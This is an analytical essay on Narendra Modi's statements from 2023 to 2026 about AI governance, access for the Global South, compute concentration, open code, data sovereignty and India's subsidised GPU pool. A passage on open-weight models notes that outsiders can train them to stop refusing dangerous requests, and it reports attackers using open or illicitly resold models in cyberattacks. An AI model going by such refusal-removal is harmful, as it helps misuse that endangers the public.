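# Narendra Modi on the Global South, the AI divide and access to compute

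## How Modi came to treat access as part of AI governance

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, holds that governing artificial intelligence means spreading it as well as restraining it. In February 2025 he co-chaired an AI summit in Paris with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South," he said there, according to the English text on his office's website, PMINDIA. He added that those countries have the greatest shortages of computing power, talent, data and money.

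The Global South is a political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Compute, which Modi listed first, is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, above all graphics processing units (GPUs). People often speak of an AI divide between countries that can build, run and profit from AI and those that cannot.

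Modi has made his case at general gatherings of leaders such as the G20 and at two forums that deal only with AI, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the AI summit series. GPAI is an intergovernmental body that India helped found in 2020. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The British hosts called theirs a summit on AI safety. India chose the label "impact" instead, a change noted in an Atlantic Council analysis before the New Delhi summit.

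### Control and access

"AI governance" can mean controlling the risks AI systems pose, through tests before release, audits, bans on certain uses and limits on the most capable models. It can also mean providing access to AI. A country that lacks chips, engineers and money may have little AI of its own to govern, and the remedies are subsidised compute, shared data, training and finance.

Control and access can conflict. If a model can help someone break into a bank's network, control may mean keeping it from most people, while access means sharing it widely. The two aims can also support each other. A health ministry with no compute and no specialists cannot test a foreign diagnostic model on its own patients, whatever rules it has. So a leader who endorses both aims has not yet committed himself to much. What he asks for under each, and how specifically, matters more.

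### From a global framework to a global compact

Modi endorsed both access and safety from early on. On 22 November 2023, near the end of India's year chairing the G20, he told a virtual summit that AI "should reach the people, and it must be safe for the society". He also called for countries to work together on global regulation, according to the text on narendramodi.in, *Prime Minister's Inaugural Statement at the Virtual G20 Summit* (2023). He gave no detail, and the only danger he named was deepfakes.

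Three weeks later, Modi spoke at greater length when he opened a GPAI summit in New Delhi. He said that AI could be the most significant tool of development in the century, but could also play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". He worried about data theft and about terrorist organisations getting AI-equipped weapons. To address such risks, according to the PMINDIA text, he called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, modelled on existing agreements between states on other international issues. It would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools" (frontier tools are the most capable of their day). He said countries should not "waste even one moment" and had to finish the framework "within a given time limit", but he did not propose a date.

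He also asked the experts in the hall regulatory questions: how much testing an AI tool should undergo before a company releases it, whether a software watermark could show that a product came from AI, and whether an audit could sort tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities.

Modi said less about access in that speech. He said that unequal access to technology had widened inequality in the last century and that humanity should not repeat that mistake. He also promised an AI mission to expand India's compute. But when he discussed the Global South, he focused on trust, arguing that developing countries would accept AI once they saw that they had a crucial role in its development. He had not yet said that AI governance must give them the means to take part.

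Fourteen months later, in Paris, Modi made access part of his definition of governance, which he said "is not just about managing risks and rivalries". He still asked for common standards to address risk, and he mentioned cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes. He began the speech with an example of bias, saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will most likely show them using their right, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. The example may explain why he treats risk and access together, since a system trained mostly on one sort of person will serve everyone else badly.

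But Modi's list no longer included the testing of frontier tools or the time limit. He devoted two sentences to the fear that machines might become more intelligent than people. He answered that only humans hold the key to their collective future, which is more a statement of faith than a reply.

At the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, Modi said that "resolving concerns and encouraging innovation should be given equal importance" in AI governance. Innovation does not guarantee access, because a few firms in a few countries could produce all of it. The only global standard he asked for, according to PMINDIA, was a way to verify the source of digital content.

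At the G20 in Johannesburg that November, he returned to the idea of a broad international agreement. He complained that technology was gathering in a few hands and named three pillars of India's approach to AI, listing equitable access first, then mass skills training and responsible deployment. He then proposed a "global compact on AI". According to the PMINDIA text, its principles are effective human oversight, safety by design (building safeguards in from the start), transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He added that systems affecting life, security or public trust must be auditable, and that people must keep final responsibility for decisions.

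The 2025 compact has more principles than the 2023 framework but less urgency. Modi set no deadline and did not mention tests for frontier models. The ban on using AI for crime adds less than it seems to, since crime is already illegal. Human oversight and auditing are more substantial, but he did not say who would do the auditing or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

### Fortune and paperclips

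Modi opened the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. He described two camps, one that finds AI frightening and talks about nothing else, and another that expects to gain from it. "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI," he said, according to the PMINDIA text. In this passage, taken alone, he dismisses the worries that had brought leaders to Bletchley Park.

Elsewhere in the address, Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which has proved both destructive and useful, and said that AI without direction would bring disruption. He asked for labels on AI-generated content and special care over children's safety. MANAV, the five-part statement of AI principles he presented that day, lists accountable governance and inclusive access as separate principles.

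He went further in a second speech that day, to the leaders' plenary, where he raised the paperclip problem. In this thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to make them. Researchers use it to illustrate how a capable system could do great harm while pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. This is a rather unusual fear about AI for a head of government to raise with his peers, but he drew a mild lesson from it, that AI needs "clear human values and guidance".

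His more practical request, according to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, was for AI companies to replace the black box with a "glass-box approach", "where safety rules can be seen and verified". He also asked the leaders to put the priorities of the Global South at the centre of AI governance. Open safety rules would let outsiders check whether a company follows them, but not whether a model that satisfies them is safe. The testing protocols he had wanted in 2023 were meant to test that.

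Modi returned to testing in June 2026, when he spoke at the G7, the group of rich democracies, in Evian, France. He asked for AI that is safe by design and for common standards and testing frameworks for its deployment, citing civil aviation and shipping as fields where common rules have benefited every country. He also made a new argument for access, saying that frontier models had become important to cyber security, that no country could be secure in cyberspace unless all were, and that access to the models "should therefore be broad and inclusive". In 2023 he had presented a role for poorer countries as a way to earn their trust, and in Paris he had presented access as a duty of governance, but at Evian he presented it as a safety measure in its own right.

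At Evian, immediately after saying that access should be broad, Modi said, in the PMINDIA text, that "democratic nations" should have such models to protect their critical infrastructure. That leaves out many governments in the Global South. He asked for the benefits of AI to reach the Global South as a whole, which is a weaker request than access to the models. If nobody is secure until everybody is, it is not obvious why only democracies should have the models for defence. A day later, at the VivaTech technology fair, he returned to the broader message. *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized* (Jacob, 2026) reported him as saying that for India AI means "All Inclusive".

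In autumn 2026 Modi's speeches on AI in India focused on security and jobs. At a science conclave in New Delhi on 27 October he warned of AI-era cyber threats to financial networks and national security, and said that AI must enrich independent thinking, according to The New Indian Express' *India must embrace future technologies, lead world in creating them* (2026). On 21 November he told a skills convocation in Lucknow that "no one can take away the livelihood of a person who possesses skills", according to The New Indian Express' *'No one can take away livelihood of skilled people'* (2026). In Paris he had said, more cautiously, that technology changes the nature of work and that people would need retraining. He next meets the other G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. India's foreign ministry confirmed the trip a week beforehand, according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi to visit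 US for G20 Summit* (2026).

### Did access displace safety?

One could read these speeches as a shift from safety to access. The best evidence is that in December 2023 Modi called for protocols for testing frontier models and wanted the work done quickly, but he asked for nothing as specific in Paris, at BRICS, in Johannesburg or in New Delhi. In New Delhi he also chided people who talk only of fear. Over the same period, the dangers he emphasized became more familiar ones, such as deepfakes and fraud.

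Critics of the New Delhi summit also point to its results. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI or its risks, unlike the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. In Seoul, AI companies had agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and to hold back any model they could not keep below them. In New Delhi, they agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. IAPS called this a retreat, but conceded that the Seoul commitments had achieved little and that several companies had yet to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

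Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, and was one of the summit's lead organisers, had answered this kind of complaint before the event. He said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", but that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and "the worst has not come true". This is not a strong reply, because frontier safety may have been discussed but was not in the declaration, and two years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are little evidence of what stronger ones will do.

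A better reply is that the Global South had been left out. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of bringing the Global South into its conversation. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, made a similar point. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* explained the shift in focus from safety to the spread of AI by much of the world's wish to take part and fear of exclusion. The agenda was therefore reasonable for most of the countries invited, but its omission of frontier risk could still do harm, since a country with no frontier laboratory can suffer from what one produces.

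A declaration is indirect evidence about Modi because many governments had to agree on it, and IAPS noted that the United States rejected global governance of AI outright. His own speeches better fit the other reading, that he linked safety and access throughout. In November 2023 he linked them in a single sentence. He raised unequal access in his most alarmed speech and the paperclip problem at his most confident summit. At Evian he asked for testing frameworks and wide access to frontier models within a few minutes of each other, which would be very hard to explain if access had displaced safety.

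Still, his requests on safety became less forceful after 2023, and the one at Evian came without the earlier deadline. It is also unclear what they mean in practice within India. Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, observed that the country was still working out how to enforce responsible AI at home.

Modi has not said what should happen when his aims of preventing misuse and widening access conflict. In 2023 he feared that terrorists would get hold of AI tools. In 2026 he wanted open code and broad access to models that matter for cyber security, but a model that helps a bank find weaknesses in its network can also help a thief find them. Apart from the phrase about democratic nations, he gave no rule in any of these speeches for deciding who may have such a model.

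## The argument that AI is concentrated in a few hands

Behind Modi's call for wider access is a complaint that too few people and countries control technology. He has not set out the whole argument in one place, but one can assemble it from speeches he gave between 2023 and 2025:

1. Unequal access to technology widened inequality in the last century, as he told the GPAI summit in December 2023.
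2. Opportunities and resources are now "increasingly concentrated in a few hands", as he told the G20 in November 2025, in PMINDIA's text.
3. This harms humanity and also obstructs innovation, he added in the same speech.
4. So the world must turn monopoly in technology into mass usage, as he had told the G7 in June 2024.

The historical premise is plausible, though Modi gave no example. In PMINDIA's text he spoke of "the inequalities present in society", which could equally mean gaps within countries or between them. A few weeks earlier, he had told a gathering of developing countries that innovations must not push North and South further apart, according to PMINDIA's *PM’s Opening Remarks during the 2nd Voice of Global South Summit*. In a LinkedIn article that December, he wrote that India wanted to ensure that the Global South would not be the last to benefit from AI, as paraphrased in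 Business Standard's *With AI, India looks to take giant leap to empower citizens* (2023). That aim is modest, because a country can stop being last to benefit from AI without owning any of it.

Just after the remark about a few hands, Modi told the G20 in Johannesburg that competition over critical technologies was intensifying. According to PMINDIA, he then said, "This is a matter of concern for humanity", and called it "an obstacle to innovation". It is unclear whether "this" meant the concentration, the competition or both, and he did not explain how either holds innovation back.

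Concentration may reduce innovation because researchers without compute cannot test their ideas at scale. The share of AI supercomputing held by governments and universities has shrunk, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so fewer people outside large companies can do such work. But those companies have produced the most capable models, and spreading the same chips thinly across the world might have delayed them. Concentration clearly narrows the group of people who can innovate. It is much harder to say whether it reduces the total amount of innovation, and Modi's premise needs more support than he gave it.

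The conclusion has a different problem, which is that mass usage does not necessarily end a monopoly. "We have to convert monopoly in technology into mass usage," Modi said, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi's remarks at the G7 Summit Outreach Session in Italy* (2024). If every clinic in a poor country took up the same American chatbot, usage would rise and so would the American company's power. Mass usage is a good answer to unequal access, the subject of the first premise, but it does not answer the complaint that a few hands hold the resources. Modi may have meant more than mass usage, since in the same passage he asked that technology help to remove social inequalities.

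### Firms, countries and blocked supplies

"A few hands" could mean a few firms or a few countries. Modi has also complained about states that withhold things others need, which is a separate problem. Competition law or public compute might reduce the power of a few firms, while a country worried about being cut off needs a second supplier or a stockpile. A remedy for one problem can worsen another. If Amazon built a large data centre in Kenya, compute would be spread over more countries, but Amazon would own more of it.

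In Johannesburg, Modi seems to have had both firms and countries in mind. He objected to technology that is "finance-centric" and "exclusive", which sounds like a complaint about companies, and to technology that is merely "national". At the BRICS summit in July 2025, he was more plainly concerned with countries. He said the world had not given the Global South's interests due importance in the "distribution of resources", according to PMINDIA's *PM’s statement during the BRICS session*, though he was not speaking specifically about AI.

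At another session of that summit, he called for secure supply chains for critical minerals and technology, and said that no country should use them "for its own selfish gain or as a weapon against others", according to PMINDIA's text. He did not name a country. The Wire (2025) put the remark in the context of China's restrictions on rare earth exports, which had caused shortages around the world.

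He repeated the warning in September 2026, when India hosted BRICS and China's president, Xi Jinping, was sitting beside him. Speaking in Hindi, he said that "the weaponisation of technology and critical minerals can create hurdles for common growth", as the news agency IANS translated it in *BRICS Summit* (2026). Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session* (2026) translates the end of the sentence as "can hinder our shared progress". He said this was why India had emphasised inclusivity in the adoption of technology. That is an odd remedy, because the more people use a technology, the more harm a foreign government does by cutting off the supply. A BRICS framework for cooperation on supply chains, which he mentioned in the same speech, addresses that danger more directly.

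The complaint applies to Washington as well as Beijing. American export controls limit the chips that China can buy and how fast its chipmaker Huawei can grow. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4% of the AI compute that the American chip designer Nvidia produces. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. China is therefore both one of the few holders of AI and a victim of blocked supply. Concentration and blocked supply are still connected, because a state can only use chips or minerals as a weapon if buyers have few other suppliers.

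### Where the compute is

The best recent figures by country come from customs records. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Japan, Europe and the Gulf states.

Smuggling makes these records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Some chips recorded as going to developing countries may therefore have been sent on elsewhere, which would leave the Global South with even fewer than the records indicate.

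In an earlier count of large clusters of AI chips, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States' share of total performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on such clusters, cautioned that the Chinese numbers are a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The 75% describes known clusters and the 72% describes flows of chips, so the difference between them does not show that compute is spreading.

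The data on firms do show a trend. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is the best support for the word "increasingly" in Modi's premise. The estimate covers chips from five designers and misses some owners. It also measures who owns the chips rather than who uses them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies host other firms' models. If a start-up in Lagos rents a GPU from Microsoft, for example, that compute counts as Microsoft's.

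*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes between how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and who supplies the chips inside them. A country could do well on the first measure and badly on the others, but most do badly on all three. According to ITPro's report on the study, *So much for data sovereignty*, only 33 countries have AI data centres, Africa and South America have a handful each, and nearly all the chips come from one maker. Territory matters for governance because a state may be able to regulate AI through the compute it hosts, an idea the same researchers examined in *Compute North vs. Compute South*.

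Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute. More than a quarter of the world's people live there. A count of host countries does not show this gap because it leaves out how much compute each country hosts.

Computing power looks far more evenly spread in a count of cloud regions, the separate locations from which a provider rents out computing, than in Epoch AI's figures. *The geography of AI compute*, a 2023 OECD pilot study, found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 86 of those regions were outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. But a cloud region may contain few advanced chips, and the study left out the clusters that companies keep for themselves. Even within the OECD, only 13 countries had public cloud compute suited to training advanced models as well as running them.

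Frontier models are even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train them, according to an August 2026 chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The chart does not cover everything a country can do with AI, and a small but useful model for Swahili speakers would barely register on it.

AI revenue is uneven even between the two leaders, the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Governments outside the United States are now backing compute projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. But Epoch AI notes that private companies appear to own most of these projects.

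Modi's second premise is therefore true of both firms and countries, though these figures show growing concentration only for firms. The premise is also widely shared among his peers. Science academies from 13 countries, most of them BRICS members, said in a joint statement that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" (BRICS Science Academies, 2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences was among the signatories.

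### Chips or adoption

Even if all these figures are correct, chips may be the wrong priority. Poor countries may gain little from more compute if their firms lack reliable power and staff who can use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as barriers to adoption. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap models adapted to particular tasks and local languages, over building frontier models. In Sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than a quarter of firms report electricity reliable enough for digital operations, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*. ITPro's *Why AI adoption may be lagging in Global South businesses* also cites the emigration of skilled workers and the languages in which developers train models.

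*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Most African countries have an annual GDP below $200 billion. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments already deep in debt have little room for expensive AI industrial policies, but can still improve governance and help businesses use AI.

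A country can have a lot of compute without leading the world in AI use. The United States ranked 24th for AI use in 2025, with 28.3% of working-age people using it, according to a Microsoft study described in DESIblitz's *India ranks below nations like El Salvador*. Many smaller countries with far less compute ranked higher. They tend to be highly digitised, though, so their success does not show that a country with poor internet connections could do the same.

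The fullest study of the problem is New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), in which Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine how people build and use AI in the Global South. They found that adoption depends more on how well a system fits its surroundings than on how capable the model is, and that better technology alone cannot solve the problem. Gaps in adoption tend to compound for groups already excluded, particularly women. Scarcity has also led to inventive engineering, such as modular compute and "edge" systems, which run on or near the user's device instead of in a distant data centre.

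This is good evidence against judging a country's progress by its access to the best model, but weaker evidence that chips do not matter. Kapur and Rosenberg compared fit with model capability, not skills with compute. Engineers with plenty of compute would also have less reason to invent ways of saving it. Interviews and case studies can explain why a project stalled in a particular hospital, but they are less suited to measuring how much each obstacle contributes across a continent. The finding about excluded groups bears on Modi's argument, since a national stock of GPUs could leave inequalities within a society unchanged.

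Defenders of domestic compute can reply that a country that only uses AI remains dependent on its suppliers. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and its government can order it to stop selling. Modi's remarks about technology as a weapon assume this danger is real. The science academies evidently share the concern, since they want BRICS countries to be "active contributors to AI development, not merely adopters".

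But buying compute does not necessarily end the dependence. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign entities run them. Researchers at Stanford reached a similar view of the packages that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI sell to governments in the name of sovereignty. According to CIO Dive's summary of the study, these packages give customers some operational control but deepen their reliance on the seller. A country that builds on Nvidia's products, for example, would find it costly to switch to a rival. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia as a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea of AI sovereignty.

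Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, that full independence is unrealistic for most countries, but they need not rely on the United States or China. They also have more sellers to choose from, because China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer, according to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026). Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers already treat the choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

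A government with a small budget and frequent power cuts has a strong case for spending on electricity and skills training first. The case for domestic compute is better where an interruption would do serious damage, such as in a hospital network or a payments system. There, a country would need enough compute to keep existing models running, which is far less than it takes to train a frontier model. Modi has not said whether he has in mind mass usage, which requires hardly any compute at home, or protection against a hostile supplier, which requires a good deal more.

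## What democratising AI means for code, data and computing power

Modi's usual word for the remedy is "democratise". According to PMINDIA's text, he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that "AI must be democratized" because it must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material". The word can refer to using AI, building it, sharing the money it makes or helping to write its rules, and one can happen without the others.

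Modi's meaning seems to shift with his audience. On 6 October 2026 he met the board of the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. He told them that democratising technology was essential if nobody was to be left behind, and that digital services should be affordable, particularly in the Global South, according to Rediff's *Modi Calls For Democratisation Of Technology For Global South* (2026). These remarks concern people's use of technology, as one might expect with an audience of mobile operators. He also praised digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state-backed systems on which others can build services, such as India's systems for identity and payments.

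Modi also told the G20 in Johannesburg that technology should follow "open-source" models rather than "exclusive" ones, according to PMINDIA, and in New Delhi he asked for open code. Open code is useful mainly to people who want to build with it.

### Open code

In New Delhi, Modi complained that some countries and companies consider AI a "strategic asset" and want to develop it in secret. He said India thinks differently, arguing that once code is open, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better". He asked his audience to develop AI as a "Global Common Good".

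This argument works well for ordinary software, where anyone who can read a program can find a bug and propose a repair, but less well for AI. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can read those as a programmer reads code. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can test such a model thoroughly and adapt it to Tamil or Swahili. They can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If someone finds a serious flaw, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old copies.

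Open-weight models are now nearly as capable as closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A start-up in Nairobi that can accept being a few months behind can therefore use a very good model without anyone's permission, which is much of what Modi wants. No supplier can withdraw a model that the start-up has already downloaded, though a Chinese company could stop publishing new ones. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* describes Chinese models as attractive for AI development in India, where developers have struggled to build frontier models from scratch.

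The claim about safety is harder to defend. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Open models therefore helped them, but closing those models would not have stopped the attackers who bought access illicitly. The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

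That is more reassuring for a bank in London than for a district hospital with old computers and no security staff. It is also a judgement about the attacks so far. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security. Defenders therefore have about half a year after a new ability appears in a closed model before anyone can download an open model that has it. Modi has not said how countries with weak defences should use that time.

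India's own programme does not require the openness Modi recommends. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) points out that people who train models on subsidised Indian compute have no duty to share the models or the data. In August 2026 the government told parliament that it was supporting 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and that the applicants would keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The state is to get a 1–2% stake in one of the companies, Sarvam, in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Shares are a reasonable return on public money, but they do not make a model a common good. Takshashila Institution proposes giving developers vouchers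 for any compliant cloud service and requiring them to publish what they build. Some firms would probably refuse help on those terms, since their rivals could use the results.

### Whose data

Modi presented MANAV in the same New Delhi speech. The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. He explained most of them in ways few would dispute, saying that AI should follow ethical guidelines, have transparent rules and oversight, and be lawful and verifiable. On access, he said that AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier". But he explained national sovereignty with the sentence "Data belongs to those who generate it", which is not obviously about nations.

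Suppose a patient in Chennai has a scan. If the data belong to her, she may send them to a laboratory in Boston and refuse to let an Indian company train a model on them. If the data belong to India, the government may forbid the transfer and allow the training.

Both ideas are present in India. Data protection rules of November 2025 require a person's free, specific and informed consent, according to a policy brief by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. Under a related framework, people can share their own bank records with other services through licensed "consent managers". This gives them some control, though a right to consent is less than ownership. By contrast, *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses "data sovereignty" to mean keeping critical data and compute within national jurisdiction.

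Modi told the leaders' plenary that AI training must respect data sovereignty and rest on a trusted global data framework, according to PMINDIA's paraphrase. He probably meant the state's sovereignty, because he had put the principle under the word "national" and only governments could negotiate such a framework. The principle's moral appeal comes from the people who generate the data, but it seems to give most of the power to the state.

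Either kind of sovereignty makes it harder to pool data, because someone has to give permission. India's national platform for datasets, AIKosh, mostly avoids the problem by leaving out personal data. The Centre for Society and Policy counted 3,528 datasets there in November 2025, including census data, satellite images and language resources. Some were open to all, and others required registration or permission. Modi cited more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models when he spoke to the leaders in February, according to PMINDIA. But the most personal data includes medical and financial records, which would be among the most useful for AI.

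Asking people for their data has worked poorly so far. The Centre for Society and Policy reports that Bhasha Daan, a campaign to collect voice recordings, gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples, or fewer than 4,000 for each of India's 22 scheduled languages if spread evenly. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed an industry proposal for data trusts, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The trusts would host datasets for particular sectors under agreed rules of use, with the stated aim of helping start-ups, researchers and companies. A trust would fit Modi's principle better if the people who generate the data had a say in its rules.

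Some critics think that India should spend more on data and less on chips. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the IndiaAI Mission is wasting the more than 40% of its budget that goes to compute subsidies, because computing gets cheaper without public help. That is probably true over a decade, but it did not help the Indian founders who were waiting months for chips in autumn 2026. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, made an argument for data that does not depend on falling prices. He told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that 50,000 top-end chips "will not save you if you have a thin training corpus" for Indian languages.

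### How the public GPUs work

The government has budgeted about Rs 104 billion ($1.07 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta supply most of the GPUs and bid to rent them out by the hour, and the lowest bid sets the price. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the first bids averaged Rs 115.85 per GPU-hour, 42% below market prices. The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Users pay roughly Rs 65 to Rs 92 ($0.67 to $0.95) an hour, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags*.

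Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can apply through an online portal. An established researcher who pays full price can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours automatically if chips are free. A committee reviews larger requests and any request for a subsidy, so applicants who cannot afford the full price always face review. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social value, and the team's experience.

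According to PMINDIA, Modi told the leaders in February 2026 that 38,000 GPUs were available and that 24,000 more would follow within six months. The additional GPUs do not seem to have arrived. Sahdev still gave the total as 38,000 in August, and in October an official said the government "will onboard 10,000 new GPUs" in the latest round of bidding, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Singh and colleagues mention a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026, which India now looks very unlikely to meet.

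India's public pool of 38,000 GPUs amounts to about 27 per million people in a population of 1.4 billion. That is too few to spread the ability to build AI by dividing them evenly. The ratio does not measure need, since most people don't want to train a model. One training run for a frontier model can take 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, or about a quarter to a half of the pool. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted 200,000 chips in Colossus, a single cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI, in March 2025. That is more than five times India's public total, and leading laboratories have kept building since.

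Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should therefore concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players". Subbarao preferred to give researchers working on languages and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and to give start-ups more as they showed results. Even if one Indian firm got all the GPUs, it would have a fifth as many as xAI had in early 2025. If India cannot match companies like xAI either way, it may as well use the GPUs to help more people.

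The pool is much better suited to medium-sized projects. Running 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost Rs 46.8 million (about $480,000) at Rs 65 per GPU-hour, or about $680,000 at Rs 92. The Centre for Society and Policy, whose project Amazon's cloud business helped fund, quotes international cloud prices of $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for an Nvidia A100, an older chip. At those prices the same run would cost $2.6 million to $3 million, though large customers can usually negotiate.

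Getting the chips for a whole month may be harder than paying for them. A consultant, Abhijeet Kate, told Singh that leases last at most seven days, so this run would need four renewals. The run would also be unusually large. By August the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 each. The entire pool could supply that many hours in a little over ten days. The approved total may leave out the biggest users, because the government listed its foundation models separately.

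### Idle chips and long queues

Other evidence suggests that much of the pool is idle. Takshashila Institution found just over 300 users in February 2026, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. In October, Rhodium Group called India's domestic compute "severely underutilized" despite the subsidised rates. A senior official admitted to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

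Yet that same month Indian companies were complaining that they could not get GPUs. According to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders were waiting three to four months for deliveries. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, had been told to expect three to six. Open code is worth most to people who also have chips, partly because they can run open models on their own GPUs at a fixed cost, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes.

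Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucratic delay keeps these companies from using the idle public chips. Kate said that more than 60% of start-ups asking for access want to run finished models for their customers, and a chatbot is of little use to customers if it loses its chips after a week. Subbarao pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the facts better than a simple lack of interest would. Rhodium Group attributes the underuse to weak domestic demand, but some demand may be going elsewhere because the public pool does not offer what companies need.

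The government's latest remedy is to guarantee demand by buying five years of GPU time from the winning bidders in the new round and passing it on to users as they apply. If that covers every hour of 10,000 GPUs, the government would buy 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier average price of about Rs 115 an hour, this would cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half the mission's budget, before users paid their share. The risk of losing money on idle chips would shift from suppliers to taxpayers. Officials also want to let suppliers sell compute to anyone in the world at commercial rates. This is sensible, since an unused chip loses value every month, but it is far from Modi's promise to the G20 that the programme would take the benefits of AI to "every district and every language".

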